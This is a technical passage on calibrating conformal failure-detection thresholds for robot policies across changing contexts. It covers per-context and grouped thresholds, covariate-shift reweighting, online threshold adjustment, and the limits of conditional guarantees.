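Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate ROC area differently from an ordinary AUROC. They vary the target, plot the resulting false-alarm and detection rates, and measure the area under only that stretch of the curve. A detector that always predicts failure produces a single point, so its area is 0, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5. A perfect detector whose false-alarm rate ranged only from 0 to 20% would score 0.2, less than the 0.5 for a random detector whose rate ranged from 0 to 100%. A larger area can therefore mean better separation or just a wider range of false-alarm rates.

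Adding the altered runs to calibration alone, with SAFE's network unchanged, raised the area on the real arm with π0 from 0.263 to 0.342. The failure scores did not change, so the altered runs may not deserve full credit for the gain. At least part of it may come from a wider sweep, though the shape of the time-varying threshold also changed.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST doesn't restore the conformal guarantee. A threshold calibrated on a mixture of ordinary and altered runs covers new runs from that mixture, but real-world conditions may differ from it. Making the mixture broader didn't reliably help. Pools of runs with different lighting, table textures and grammatical forms generally did worse than pools with distracting objects and paraphrases, although they gave a larger ROC area for π0.

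Training in simulation may save some of the effort of collecting real runs. On the real arm with π0, a network trained only on simulated runs and calibrated on altered real runs had an F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.478 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs.

### A threshold for each context

The most direct remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each context. The engineer has to know which context the robot is in and needs at least 19 acceptable runs from each one for a 5% false-alarm rate, or 99 for 1%. Ten warehouses would need at least 190 runs in total for the 5% rate, or 990 for 1%.

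A threshold calibrated on 19 runs, the bare minimum, has a 13.5% chance of a real false-alarm rate above 10%. If ten warehouses each calibrate a threshold independently on 19 runs, there is a 77% chance that at least one has a rate that high. More runs per warehouse would reduce this risk.

Grouping similar contexts, as in Mondrian conformal prediction, needs less data than calibrating each context separately. An engineer might use one threshold for all narrow corridors and another for all open halls. Each group's guarantee is still an average over its contexts, so one awkward corridor can have most of the alarms. The engineer should also fix the groups before looking at the calibration scores, since choosing groups to fit those scores would invalidate the guarantee.

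Groups can overlap. A run at night in the rain belongs to both the night group and the rain group, and the monitor can use the higher of the two thresholds. Raising a threshold can add missed failures but not false alarms, so the false-alarm rate stays within the target for each group.

A new building in a familiar group can use the group's threshold on its first day, but the threshold carries no guarantee for that particular building unless the building is exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

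### Reweighting old runs

If the robot goes to the same kinds of places in different proportions, the engineer can reuse the old runs by giving more weight to those that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each run by a likelihood ratio,

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $x$ describes the context, $p$ is how common it was during calibration and $q$ is how common it is now. For a new run in context $x$, the threshold is the smallest $\gamma$ that satisfies

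$$\sum_{i:\,S_i \le \gamma} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)\right)$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the idea with two groups whose frequencies change, and a similar example works for a robot.

Suppose a robot spent 80% of its time in plazas and 20% in corridors, and its engineer has scores from 80 acceptable plaza runs and 19 acceptable corridor runs. Every corridor run scored higher than every plaza run. If the target is to flag 10% of acceptable runs, the ordinary threshold is the 90th-smallest score, which is also the 10th-smallest corridor score. This threshold flags half of acceptable corridor runs, which was 10% of all acceptable runs under the old mix. If the robot now spends half its time in corridors, the same threshold flags 25%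 of all acceptable runs.

The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for plaza runs and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for corridor runs. The weighted threshold is the 16th-smallest corridor score. It again flags the right share of acceptable runs overall, 10%, but it still flags 20% of them in corridors and none in plazas.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 10% error target. Ordinary conformal intervals missed 9.8% of new values when the conditions stayed the same and 17.8% when the researchers shifted them. Weighting with the true ratios reduced the 17.8% miss rate to 9.2%, and weighting with estimated ratios reduced it to 9.0%.

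They estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell old conditions from new ones. If it gives probability $\hat p(x)$ that conditions $x$ are new, the weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. This needs plenty of data from the new setting, but no outcome labels. A failure monitor's guarantee, however, covers only acceptable runs. If the new setting has many failures, weights estimated from its unlabelled runs can be wrong, and someone may have to label a sample.

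Unequal weights also make the data count for less. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of runs is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

which gives about 63 for the 99 plaza and corridor runs. Rare contexts that become common are the hardest case. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small region has a ratio of about 21 and everywhere else has about 0.99. Some bounds on how far a particular threshold can be off scale with the largest ratio, so they treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. The rule of thumb puts the loss at only about a sixth.

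The method makes two assumptions that can easily fail in a new place. First, the scores of acceptable runs in a given context must have the same distribution as before, so the method can't correct for a worn sensor or for pedestrians who behave differently in the same kind of corridor. Second, every new context must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If the robot never entered a stairwell during calibration, there are no stairwell runs to reweight.

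### Adjusting the threshold as runs come in

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that assumes nothing about how the setting changes. Instead of keeping the target $\alpha$ fixed, the monitor updates a working value $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

For a failure monitor, $t$ counts the acceptable runs, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if acceptable run $t$ set off an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The monitor calculates each threshold from $\alpha_t$ in the usual way. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a false alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which raises the threshold, and an acceptable run without an alarm raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one acceptable run in 20 sets off an alarm.

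After $T$ acceptable runs, the observed false-alarm rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \eta}{\eta\,T}$$

whatever order the scores arrive in. With the values above and $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, that is 96 divided by $T$, so a guarantee of being within one percentage point takes 9,600 acceptable runs. Larger steps shorten this but make the threshold jump around more.

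The rule can also hit its false-alarm target by keeping the monitor off most of the time. Suppose the monitor has 50 calibration scores, and every acceptable run in the new setting scores higher than all of them. After four false alarms, $\alpha_t$ is so low that the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor switches off. It switches on again once enough runs have passed, raises a false alarm, and switches off for about 19 more acceptable runs. The false-alarm rate settles at 5%, but the monitor misses any failures that occur while it is off. Adding scores from the new setting to the calibration set avoids this.

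Feedback is the larger difficulty for robots. Someone has to judge whether each run was acceptable, and if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out how the run would have ended. Leaving out the stopped runs leaves only runs without false alarms, so $\alpha_t$ keeps rising and the monitor becomes increasingly sensitive. Counting them all as false alarms raises the threshold instead. Engineers could let some flagged runs continue under supervision, or have a person review each alarm, if that is safe and they can afford it.

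### Why no method can cover every context

Keeping false alarms below 5% in every situation, with a threshold that adapts to each one and no assumptions about the scores, is the kind of exact requirement that Tibshirani and colleagues call "far too strong".

A context can include continuous quantities such as speed, light level and the distance to the nearest person, so no two runs share exactly the same context. The calibration data almost certainly has no runs extremely close to a given context, so the data would look the same even if acceptable runs in that context scored a thousand times higher than elsewhere. A monitor whose guarantee holds for every possible distribution has to allow for this. Its threshold in that context must therefore be infinite at least 95% of the time, and it can do no better than raise alarms at random.

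Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examined a weaker guarantee, that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ in every group of contexts that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all runs. A simple way to achieve this is to calibrate the threshold on the whole mixture to a false-alarm rate of $\alpha\delta$. To guarantee 5% in every group with at least 10% of the runs, the overall rate has to be 0.5%. Then even if all the false alarms fell in one such group, its rate would be at most 5%. This requires at least 199 acceptable runs for calibration, and the higher threshold will miss more failures. They showed that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better.

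Engineers can still set a separate threshold for each place on a fixed list, because each place can supply its own calibration runs. They can also accept an approximate guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new run, which controls the error on average over contexts similar to the new one.

### Whether a probability-based score would help

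One threshold would work everywhere if acceptable runs had the same distribution of scores in every context. Generalized regret doesn't ensure this. Its maximum is lower where there are more good plans, so a threshold calibrated in corridors can be higher than any score possible in a plaza.

An engineer can put any score on a common probability scale by ranking it against acceptable runs from the same context:

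$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}$$

In any context with enough calibration runs, an acceptable run has at most a 5% chance of getting a $p$ of 0.05 or less. Flagging runs with $p \le 0.05$ is the same as using a separate threshold for each context, so it needs the same 19 calibration runs in each one. Better-plan mass could work without calibration runs if the planner's own probabilities were right, but those are most likely to be wrong in a new setting.

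Nobody appears to have tested a calibrated threshold on generalized regret in a second context. The closest evidence, from scores that use a policy's action probabilities without hindsight, isn't encouraging. Entropy has the same unit everywhere and doesn't depend on a reward scale, yet its balanced accuracy in the 12 altered suites ranged from 0.499 to 0.848. In the SAFE experiments, four scores based on the probabilities of a model's action tokens had average AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.56 on seen tasks and 0.54 to 0.62 on unseen ones.

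These results don't settle whether a regret threshold would transfer, since regret is calculated with the advantage of hindsight about what people did. Such a threshold might transfer reasonably well between contexts that offer a similar number of good plans, such as two motorway junctions. Regret could also provide some of the feedback that online adjustment needs, if it were used to decide which of a live monitor's alarms were false. Any mistakes in the regret scores would then affect the adjusted threshold, and when an alarm had stopped a run early, someone would still need to judge how the run would have ended.
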